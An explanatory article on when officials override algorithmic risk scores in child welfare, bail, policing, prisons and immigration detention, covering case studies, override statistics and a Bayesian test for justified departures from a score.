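# Human override of machine scores in high-stakes decisions

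## What does it mean to call a machine score an indication?

Human override is a person's decision to depart from a computer program's score for a case, or from the action attached to that score. A score here is a number or category, usually a predicted risk, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or that a child will come to harm at home. Courts, welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and employers use such scores in decisions about people. They often describe the score as an indication, meaning one piece of evidence that an official weighs with others and may set aside. Critics doubt that officials can really set it aside. Most of the evidence from real-world use concerns simple statistical tools of the 2010s, which worked from database fields and could not read a case file as newer language models can.

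Suppose that in 2017 a teacher calls the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry. The call screener enters the members of the household into a program and gets a score of 18 out of 20. The screener and a supervisor must now decide whether to investigate the family. A needless investigation intrudes on the parents and may stigmatise them, but failing to investigate when it is needed may leave a child in danger. How they should use the score depends on how the program calculated it and what consequences the county attaches to it.

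### From old records to a recommendation

According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the developers built the program from 76,964 records of children named in calls between 2010 and 2014, and traced what happened to each child over the next two years. They chose from more than 800 variables, including earlier calls, jail bookings, welfare benefits and mental-health treatment. They fitted a probit regression, a standard method that gives each variable a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, and discarded weak predictors until 112 remained. One model estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care if the county investigated, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child if the county did not investigate.

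The program then sorted the probabilities into twenty equal bands, so that a 20 marks the top 5 percent. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the household. An 18 is therefore a rank, not a 90 percent probability. In the developers' own figures, about 22 percent of the cases in the highest risk group led to foster care within two years, against about 2 percent in the lowest. The score separates the groups well, but most of the highest-risk cases did not lead to foster care within that time.

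A recommendation is an action attached to a score, such as "investigate" or "release". Somebody has to choose the cut-off at which the action applies. Allegheny's developers set theirs to flag as many as possible of the children in the county's records of fatal and near-fatal abuse. The group above the cut-off included 49 percent of those children and 24 percent of all calls. A lower cut-off would have flagged more of the children but sent investigators to more families, and a regression cannot determine which of those effects matters more.

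Kentucky's 2011 bail tool follows the same steps and is simple enough to work by hand. It had twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces with their points in *Who decides?*. Take a defendant with another case pending (7 points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and no verified local address (2). The total is 13, which counts as "moderate" risk. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and make the defendant "high" risk. Judges heard only the risk level, over the telephone. In June 2011 a new state law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

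The legislature also chose the cut-off. Before the law, judges had set no money bail in 32 percent of cases, while 90 percent of cases fell below the new cut-off of 14 points. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature wanted more lenient decisions, so it applied a higher cut-off to the same scores.

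### Evidence, default, instruction

An official can treat the same score as evidence, as a default or as an instruction. If the score is evidence, the official weighs it with everything else, and no outcome follows automatically. If it is a default, an outcome takes effect unless somebody acts to change it. If it is an instruction, the official must carry out the action attached to it. "Indication" properly describes only a score used as evidence, although organisations apply that word, or similar ones, to all three.

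In the hotline's first version, which ran from August 2016 to November 2018, a score of 18 could be an indication, an instruction or a default. If it came from the model of repeat calls, the screener saw the number and a risk class and could weigh them freely. If it came from the foster-care model, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" alert, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the call (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). That score was effectively an instruction for a screener acting alone and a default for the supervisor.

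The county's wording was inconsistent. The developers wrote that screeners "would be required to accept" flagged calls. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) puts the word "mandatory" in quotation marks and notes that supervisors may override. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes investigation as "the default action" for such calls. The last description fits the approval rule best, but a new screener would have had little way to know this from the word "mandatory" on the screen.

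The second version of the tool explicitly supplied evidence for most calls and a default decision for the rest. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that for 72 percent of calls, staff saw a score on a coloured bar and had full discretion. Another 24 percent fell under a "high-risk protocol", which set the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor overrode it with a written justification. For the remaining 4 percent, the program recommended closing the call.

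On the later hotline, if a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a score of 18 to 20, and the software has already selected an investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can change the selection, and the department says they regularly do. The display still removes evidence while keeping the recommendation, because the screener can no longer tell an 18 from a 20. The county has also expanded the low-risk protocol. In 2019 it covered scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12 years old. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 where every child was at least 7.

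A score officially called an indication can have more influence than that term suggests if rejecting it takes slightly more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a program that recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, which summarises a complaint of August 2025, objects that caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and that they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. In a decision by the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, the Home Office answers that the program "provides recommendations only", that staff may accept or reject them, and that it sets no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because caseworkers can be free to reject a recommendation even if doing so takes more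 work. Neither establishes how often the extra work changes a decision.

The same complaint covers a tool for reviewing the ankle tags that some migrants must wear. According to Privacy International, reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and an automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. If that is right, the harm score works as an instruction, even if reviewers have discretion over other parts of the decision.

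In Kentucky, the effect of attaching a recommendation to a risk level can be measured by itself, because the risk levels were the same before and after the law. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the telephone. Even so, Albright finds that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases close to the cut-off. This estimate accounts for the fact that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. If a recommendation only passed on information, judges who already knew the risk level should have decided cases as before. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can blame the legislature if someone they release then offends. The court data fit this explanation but don't show what the judges were thinking.

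### How much the person can do

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must act before an automated output takes effect. How much power that person has varies widely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, sorts these arrangements by what the person's answers can change. It uses a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the person is the outside source. A question counts as "real" only if different answers leave different sets of possible results.

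Their classification has three levels:

- In *trivial monitoring* the program asks no real question. The person can let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* it asks exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* it asks more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes further after each answer. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

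A route planner can work at any of these levels. It may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or it may ask when the driver needs to arrive, process the answer, ask who else is coming, and then suggest taking the train instead.

The hotline is an endpoint action, because the supervisor's choice whether to investigate becomes the result. But a supervisor who confirms every preselected answer is only monitoring, even though the screen and the rules haven't changed. Chiodo and colleagues interpret a court case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA as this kind of shift from an endpoint action to monitoring.

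They favour involved interaction because it gives a person more chances to notice a mistake and breaks an opaque computation into smaller pieces. It is also more practical. A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't use a list of about a million options, even though choosing from the list is formally equivalent. They concede that many small exchanges may do little to change the output, and that the more often person and program take turns, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result.

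The scheme has a further limit for scores about people, because it counts the questions but does not account for what the person knows. A screener who has spent half an hour on the phone with the teacher has private information, which is knowledge about the case that the program lacks. Some of this will be contextual cues, facts with no field in the form or the model, such as that the child's mother went into hospital on Monday. One final choice by that screener may be worth more than ten answers from someone who looks only at the database the program has already used.

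### Errors in both directions

People can misuse the power to override in opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a screener sees a score of 3 and closes the call without asking about the bruises that the teacher mentioned. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a county investigates a family because of a score of 18, but the jail record behind the score belongs to another man with the same name. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

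De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly dealt with diagnosis, in cockpits and clinics, where someone could in principle find the true answer. Work on algorithm aversion has mostly dealt with forecasts. The hotline score is a forecast, so no one can look up the right answer when the screener makes the decision.

They also warn against treating every departure from the score as distrust. A supervisor may fully believe a score of 18 and still send nobody because a colleague visited the family last week. That is an override but not a corrective override, which is a departure from a score that was wrong.

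### Four questions to ask of any system

Calling a machine score an indication raises four questions: whether people may depart from it, whether they do, whether they do so in the right cases, and whether the score still informs their decisions. Rules and software determine what people may do, and a log of decisions shows how often they depart from the score. The log alone cannot show whether they depart from it in the right cases.

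Suppose a score is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An office that follows every score makes 100 errors. Offices A and B each override the score in 50 cases.

| | Follows every score | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Where the score was wrong (error removed) | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Where the score was right (error added) | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left | 100 | 70 | 140 |

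Office B's overrides do no better than chance. The score is wrong in a tenth of all cases, so 50 random overrides would correct about 5 errors. Both offices override 5 percent of scores, but Office B makes twice as many errors as the other. In general, if the score is wrong in *W* cases and people override it *n* times, correcting an error in *c* of them, then *W* + *n* − 2*c* errors remain. Overriding therefore reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides correct one. This formula treats all errors as equal, which a child-welfare office would not do, and it assumes that somebody eventually learns the right answer.

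A good result may not show whether the score influenced the decisions. Imagine an Office C whose staff never look at the score. Their decisions differ from it in 120 cases, and the score is wrong in 75 of those, so they end with 70 errors, the same as Office A. The staff are fully independent of the score, but it is not an indication to them because it plays no part in their decisions. The error count cannot distinguish the two offices. To tell them apart, someone would have to hide or alter the score in some cases and see whether the decisions change.

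## When is a person right to depart from a score?

The best-known example of a justified override comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who spent much of his career arguing for formulas. In the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a certain man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home, however well the formula has done in the past.

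The formula omits broken legs because they are rare. A sample of a few hundred cinema-goers may not contain a single one, which would leave no data for estimating its weight. The observer does not need such data to know that a man with a broken leg will probably stay home. The fact is also easy to check, and it matters so much that nobody has to balance it against the man's age or his taste in films. Officials seldom learn anything so decisive. A screener on the Allegheny hotline may feel that a mother sounded evasive, but that impression is hard to verify and only loosely related to whether her child is in danger.

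### Too many broken legs

In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that people might improve on a formula by overriding it in truly exceptional cases, but they argued that people see too many exceptions. They wrote that clinicians who can freely change a formula's conclusions make more wrong changes than right ones.

This reply drew on decades of studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which a person weighs the facts informally, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 such studies, on matters such as diagnosis, parole violation, bankruptcy and success in training. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, people were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two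 were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 60 and 50 percent correct.

In most of these studies, the people had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. If broken legs (decisive facts that the formula leaves out) were common and people were good at recognising them, the extra information should have given people the advantage. Experience and professional training made little difference either.

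An early comparison of a formula's predictions with counsellors' predictions involved 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. The formula predicted their first university grades from their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors had the same two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about each student and an interview. According to Meehl's account, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the men's actual grades, and the counsellors' had a correlation of 0.35. For women, the correlations were 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors.

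These studies mostly compare a person with a formula, whereas an official considering an override has already seen the formula's prediction. Another study in Meehl's book comes closer to this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and eleven did worse than the formula. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The formula did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones with it.

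The Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* opposes a right of appeal from a machine to a person on the grounds that adding human review to a simple tool tends to produce more mistakes, a finding it credits to Meehl's book. The book only weakly supports so general a claim, because it mainly compares formulas with unaided people. Studies of judges' actual overrides test the claim more directly.

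A more sweeping objection rejects case-by-case correction altogether. If a tool predicts more accurately than unaided people, officials who adjust its predictions will tend to make them worse. If it predicts less accurately, the office should stop using it until somebody repairs it, because officials have no reliable way to work out how far each score is off. On this view, discretion can't make up for a poor tool. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court assumed that it could, when it upheld a prison sentence in which the judge had cited scores from a risk tool called COMPAS. The court expected judges to use their discretion in assessing such scores.

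The objection that formulas beat people on average is convincing when an official only reconsiders facts the tool has already used. It is much weaker when the official knows of a "broken leg", a decisive fact the tool has not used. A formula that beats people over a thousand cases can still be wrong about one man, and the official may know which man. The old studies could not easily have detected the benefit of overriding the formula in such cases. If one student in 200 had the equivalent of a broken leg, the Minnesota sample would have contained about one such student.

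Some evidence from hospitals supports overriding a score only when one is sure. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues of triage nurses, who assess patients on arrival in the emergency department. When the nurses predicted whether a patient would be admitted, they were right 68.9 percent of the time, and they did worse than a scoring tool overall. But they did better than the tool when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. Cameron's team suggested using the tool and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain.

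### How strong must the new fact be?

Probability theory gives a test for when a new fact justifies an override. It is easiest to state in odds, meaning the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A risk of 20 percent is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The test also needs the fact's likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the fact if the outcome is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if the outcome is not coming

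Bayes' rule then combines the two:

new odds = odds from the score × likelihood ratio

Suppose an office acts only when the risk is at least 50 percent, which is odds of 1. A new fact can raise a case's odds from 0.25 to 1 only if its likelihood ratio is at least 4, meaning the fact is at least four times as likely to appear in cases where the outcome will occur as in cases where it will not.

The risk above which a case should be investigated depends on how bad the two kinds of error are. If the risk that the child is in danger is *p*, closing the case has an expected harm of *p* times the harm of missing a child in danger. Investigating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless investigation. Investigating is therefore better when the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), exceed the harm of a needless investigation divided by the harm of missing a child in danger. If the two errors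 are equally bad, the cut-off is a risk of 50 percent. If missing a child in danger is four times as bad, the cut-off is odds of 0.25, or a risk of 20 percent.

| Risk according to the score | Ratio at which to investigate, if both errors are equally bad | Ratio at which to investigate, if a missed child is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 12.25 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

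The table qualifies the advice to override only for broken legs, because a fact has to be extraordinary to change the decision when the score is far from the cut-off, but ordinary facts are enough when it is close. Families in Allegheny's highest-risk group have a 22 percent rate of foster care. With a cut-off of 20 percent, a mildly reassuring fact with a likelihood ratio below about 0.89 would be reason enough not to investigate one of these families.

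The man with the broken leg easily passes the test. If the formula gives him a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema, his odds of going are 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is a hundred times rarer among men who go than among men who stay at home, his odds fall to 0.09 to 1, a chance of about 8 percent.

Alarming facts often don't raise the risk enough to justify departing from a score. Suppose teachers mention hunger in 60 percent of the calls that end in foster care and in 30 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a report of hunger raises a 20 percent risk to 33 percent. That increase matters, but the risk is still below a cut-off of 50 percent. A screener who remembers the worst cases will recall that most of those children were hungry. Hungry children who never needed foster care are harder to recall, and leaving them out makes the ratio look larger than it is. This is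 one way people come to see too many exceptions to the score.

Officials will usually have to guess the ratio, because there are no statistics on a fact that the database has no field for. Even a rough guess is useful. Someone who would override a score of 2 percent should be able to explain why the new fact is dozens of times more common in the bad cases than in the others.

### Facts the score already contains

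A person who knows the score must count only what a fact adds to it. Suppose a screener hears that a child's father was in jail last year, and the program has already counted his jail record. Without that record, the risk would have been 10 percent, or odds of 0.11. The record has a likelihood ratio of 2.25, so the program reports 20 percent. If the screener now raises the risk because of the jail term, this multiplies the odds by 2.25 a second time and puts the risk at 36 percent without any new information.

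A score can partly reflect a fact even when the program has no field for it, so checking for a field isn't enough. An eviction notice may be missing from the database, but families who receive one may also be more likely to claim welfare benefits, which the program counts. The score then reflects part of what the screener would learn from the notice. Strictly speaking, the likelihood ratio has to come from comparing cases with the same program inputs.

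Double counting can make even an informative score harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse a decision-maker who treats a program's output as independent evidence when both have partly used the same facts. In their model, the output helps if the new information in it is worth more than the mistakes the person makes in combining it with what they know. The result depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the program's information that the person already has:

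- With little overlap, seeing the output helps even a person who double counts.
- With moderate overlap, a weak program makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one improves them.
- With high overlap, the best choice is the person alone or, once the program is good enough, the program alone.

These results describe an idealised person who never learns to discount shared evidence. Radiologists seem to behave somewhat like this. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the predictions and their own information.

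*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains how an office can test whether its staff have information that is missing from a program's inputs. If an expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, then among cases with the same inputs, the expert's prediction should be unrelated to the outcome. If it is related, the expert has used something that no program with those inputs could have used.

Suppose a program cannot distinguish between 200 families, each with a 20 percent risk, and 40 of their cases end in foster care. Screeners were worried about 50 of the 200 families, including 25 of the 40 with the bad outcome (62.5 percent) and 25 of the other 160 (15.6 percent). Their worry therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, exactly enough to raise a family's risk from 20 to 50 percent. If only 10 of the 50 had been among the 40, the ratio would have been 1 and their worry would have added nothing.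 Because the program cannot distinguish between these families, comparing them avoids counting information already in the score twice. The comparison requires the office to record the screeners' worry at the time and learn the outcome for every family.

Few families have exactly the same data, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) groups cases that no algorithm in a given class can usefully tell apart. It then checks whether human judgement tracks the outcome within each group. Where it does, the method uses that judgement to improve the prediction. Those groups are also natural candidates for deferral, in which the program gives no output and passes the case to a person.

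### When the model can read the notes

Much of the private information that people had in the 2010s was in written notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes such notes at a Canadian child-welfare agency, where caseworkers record their discussions inside and outside the agency, the services they deliver and what they observe about the family.

A language model can use what a caseworker types in the case notes. If the notes say that the child's mother went into hospital on Monday, the score may already reflect that, and a screener who raises the score because of it may be counting it twice.

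Nover and colleagues tested how much advantage a professional still has over a model at six New York hospitals. At the end of triage, nurses predicted whether the hospital would admit each patient. A model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits made the same prediction from database fields and the triage notes. Over 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the model was right 85.4 percent of the time and the nurses 81.6 percent. Both figures look better than they are because the hospitals admitted only about a fifth of the patients, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The model also identified more of the patients who were admitted, 70.8 percent against the nurses' 64.8 percent.

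The researchers then combined the two predictions. With a stricter cut-off, the model alone reached 86.7 percent accuracy, and adding the nurse's answer as a vote lowered it to 86.2 percent. This comparison may understate what the nurses contributed, because the model's inputs included the triage notes and urgency grade, which already contained much of what the nurses had noticed. A yes-or-no vote also gives a nurse who is guessing as much influence as one who is sure, although Cameron's study suggests that the nurses' advantage lies in the cases where they are sure. The outcome being predicted was a decision by hospital staff, which may not have matched what the patient needed.

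The notes improved the model only modestly. With database fields alone, it had an 87.5 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who went home. Adding the notes raised this to 89.4 percent. The model used Bio-Clinical BERT, a small language model of an older kind, to process the notes, so the gain is weak evidence of how much current models could extract from them.

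*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compared second opinions from a large language model with those of board-certified physicians, for patients chosen at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model gave the better diagnoses at triage, at the first examination by a doctor, and on admission to the hospital or intensive care. Models have improved a great deal since.

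Both studies come from hospitals, where the outcome is usually known soon. A child-welfare score predicts outcomes over two years, so the size of the model's advantage may not carry over, but the reasoning does. If a strong model's score and an official's judgment are based on the same file and disagree, the disagreement alone is a poor reason to override the model. The official needs information that isn't in the file, such as the state of the kitchen during a visit, a phone call that came in after the model ran, or the fact that the jail record in the file belongs to another man.

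When an official knows a relevant fact that is missing from the file, it is often better to add it and run the model again than to override the score. If the score then changes as it should, nobody needs to override it. But if the file is corrected to show, for example, that a jail record belongs to someone else, and the score stays the same, the official has a good reason to distrust that score.

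Free text also makes double counting harder to notice, because notes contain opinions as well as facts. Suppose a caseworker writes that a family "feels wrong", and this leads the model to raise the score. The next caseworker reads the note and takes the high score as independent confirmation of it, even though both come from one person's impression.

### Judging a case on its own merits

Some reasons to depart from a score have nothing to do with accuracy. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Reuben Binns (2022) defends human involvement on grounds of individual justice, the idea that officials should judge each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully do this.

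Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains why a model cannot judge each person as an individual. It traces the idea of individual justice to Aristotle's remark that general rules cannot settle everything about human behaviour, and to a principle that German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same inputs, based on what happened to earlier people who resembled them. Adding more inputs makes the groups smaller, but the model still treats each person as a member of a group. A human decision-maker can look at facts the model lacks and weigh mitigating circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

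Imagine a defendant who missed a court hearing because he was at his dying father's bedside. A bail tool adds points for missed hearings, and suppose those points predict further absences even for people with good excuses. A judge may still think it unfair to hold that hearing against him. This judge accepts the prediction but objects to using it, so the likelihood ratio is irrelevant. Most officials who say that a family "is different", however, mean that the risk is lower than the score suggests. That is a claim about accuracy, so it has to pass the odds test.

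Law has begun to recognise a similar idea. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds such a right in European Union data protection law and sees American law moving the same way, although no jurisdiction had yet defined the right precisely.

The broken leg example raises a difficulty for Binns. The observer has never seen this man with a broken leg, and knows what it means only from other people's broken legs. If generalising from others is unjust, then human judges are unjust too. A more modest version of individual justice would require only that the decision-maker ignore no relevant fact about the person. A model that reads the whole file might meet that standard more often than a tired official does. Binns's account still sets human judges apart by their ability to recognise a new kind of reason, such as the father's deathbed. A regression lacks this ability, but the distinction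 is harder to defend for current language models, which can respond to a kind of reason that nobody defined for them in advance.

People may also fail to use the freedom that individual justice gives them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. This suggests that much of judges' everyday work is closer to following a rule than Binns's argument implies. The paper also lists good reasons for letting judges override an algorithm, including errors in the data and unusual facts about the case. Its result doesn't prove that judges overlook such facts, because a tree can fit the great majority of decisions and still miss the rare exceptions.

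Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, which requires officials to treat like cases alike, and that some people may benefit more than others from human judgement. Two defendants may have missed hearings for equally good reasons, but if only one has a lawyer who tells the judge, the judge may show mercy to that defendant and follow the score for the other.

A judge's discretion to give a score less weight does not solve the problem when the score relies on facts it should not use. The fullest version of COMPAS covers a defendant's friends and whether the defendant's parents separated. If it is wrong to keep someone in prison longer because their parents separated, the judge would have to ignore the score entirely, since giving it any weight would also give some weight to the separation.

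## How often do people override scores in practice?

Officials in some offices almost never override a score, while those in others reject more than half of the recommendations they receive. Part of the gap exists because some offices counted how often staff changed a risk level, while others counted how often a final decision differed from a recommendation.

### The 95 percent figure in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in an online form with her, and a program called VioGén converts the answers into one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes an older version of the form, with 39 items about matters such as weapons, jealousy and pregnancy. The level determines how the police protect the woman. Officers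 discreetly check on her occasionally at the lowest levels, and may guard her house or track the man's movements at the highest. Prosecutors and judges also see the level.

Officers may raise the program's level if they think it is too low. Martínez Cristóbal (2026) reports in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* that they may not lower it and must justify any change in an additional report. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the program's level in 95 percent of cases.

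Later publications have repeated this figure without a new count. Eticas Foundation's *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, introduces it with "our data show" but credits it to Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis on predicting risk levels. Martínez Cristóbal then cites the audit when stating that officers have changed only about 5 percent of levels. The figure describes police work from 2014 or earlier, though a reader could easily take it for a recent finding.

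The old figure is a poor guide to what officers do under the current rules, because the system has changed a good deal since then. In March 2019 the police began using a second calculation, which estimates the risk of a lethal assault and can raise the risk level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The software now makes some of the increases that only an officer could make before, so officers might have fewer reasons to step in. In January 2025 the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set out a new protocol.

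Officers have not always followed the rule against lowering the risk level. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the program rated a woman's risk as "low" and the officers, without further inquiries, recorded it as "not appreciated". In 2020 a Spanish court held the interior ministry responsible for her inadequate protection.

In another case, the officer could have raised the level but did not. In February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón reported threats by her husband, some of which she had recorded on her phone. VioGén rated the risk as low, and so did the officer's report. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to stop the husband from seeing their two young daughters, and seven months later the husband killed both girls.

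Even an accurate count of overrides would miss some of the judgement officers use, because they also decide whether to mark each item on the form as present. A worried officer could mark a doubtful item as present, which might raise the risk level without an override or an extra report. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but an officer who never overrides VioGén has not necessarily deferred to it.

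### Catalan prisons and Polish job centres

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to help decide about temporary leave, transfers and parole. Staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their assessments, and the program rates the risk of outcomes such as violent reoffending as low, medium or high. About 100 of the 750 daily users are "validators", who decide whether that rating fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the justice department official Jordi Camps says the result guides decisions without determining them, and estimates that the validators' rating matches the program's in at least 95 percent of cases.

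That estimate concerns the risk level, so it does not show how often prisons or judges release someone the program rated as high risk. They could accept every rating and still grant parole for other reasons.

The tool's accuracy doesn't explain such high agreement. According to an official report from 2014, an earlier version gave a medium or high rating to 77 percent of the prisoners who later reoffended, but also to 43 percent of those who did not. More than four in five of its predictions of reoffending turned out wrong. A medium rating is not necessarily a mistake when the prisoner does not reoffend, but if validators could recognise even a fair share of the ratings that were too high, they would have changed more than one in twenty.

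A 2024 audit found that the full version of RisCanvi failed to flag 72 percent of prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, according to Martínez Cristóbal's summary. The agreement rate does not show whether the validators had no better way to identify these people or suspected some of them and kept the program's level anyway.

Clerks in Polish job centres reportedly overrode a program's decisions even less often, for fewer than 1 in 100 people. From 2014 the program sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview, and the profile determined what kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change any profile. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, governed the data used for profiling. The government abolished the system in 2019.

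### The US immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adopted a risk tool in 2012 to recommend whether to detain migrants while their cases were pending. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) explains that the tool used database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It then used the two ratings to produce one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or no recommendation, in which case a supervisor decided.

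An officer reviewed the recommendation from ICE's risk assessment software, and a supervisor made the final decision. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) reports that anyone who disagreed with the tool had to enter an explanation. An ICE spokesperson quoted in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* said that officers always make the final custody decision.

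*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that until June 2017, immigration officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain.

ICE staff agreed with nearly all of the tool's detention recommendations, but they also detained most people when the tool did not recommend it, so their agreement may not reflect automation bias. Koulish and Evans report that under the rules in force from February 2015, the tool should have recommended detention without bond in 66,478 of 159,911 cases. It left nearly all the others to a supervisor. ICE detained 146,374 people without bond, so it must have detained at least 85 percent of those for whom the tool had not recommended it. Staff also had no choice in some cases, because Congress requires detention for about 18 percent of the people in ICE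 custody.

Override rates also rose and fell for reasons unrelated to the tool. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Under a single version, officers' rate of dissent fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 presidential election. The rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Under one later version, officers dissented most on Thursdays and least on Fridays. The tool's accuracy would not change from one day to the next, so these swings must reflect the officers' circumstances, caseloads or politics.

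ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it. This gave the designers a reason to change the recommendations to suit the staff, whether or not the changes improved predictions of danger or absconding. In February 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people the tool rated a low danger to the public. By May they were overriding almost 40 percent. In June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, and the override rate quickly fell.

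Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after this change, which took effect on 5 June 2017. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did so.

A made-up example shows why the fall in overrides did not mean the tool had improved. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 of 1,000 people and detention for the other 900. Staff accept every detention recommendation but reject 60 of the 100 release recommendations, so they release 40 people and have an override rate of 6 percent. The agency then changes the tool to recommend detention for everyone, and staff release only 20. The override rate falls to 2 percent, although the agency has learned nothing about who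 is dangerous and now detains 20 more people.

### Judges who disagree and judges who don't look

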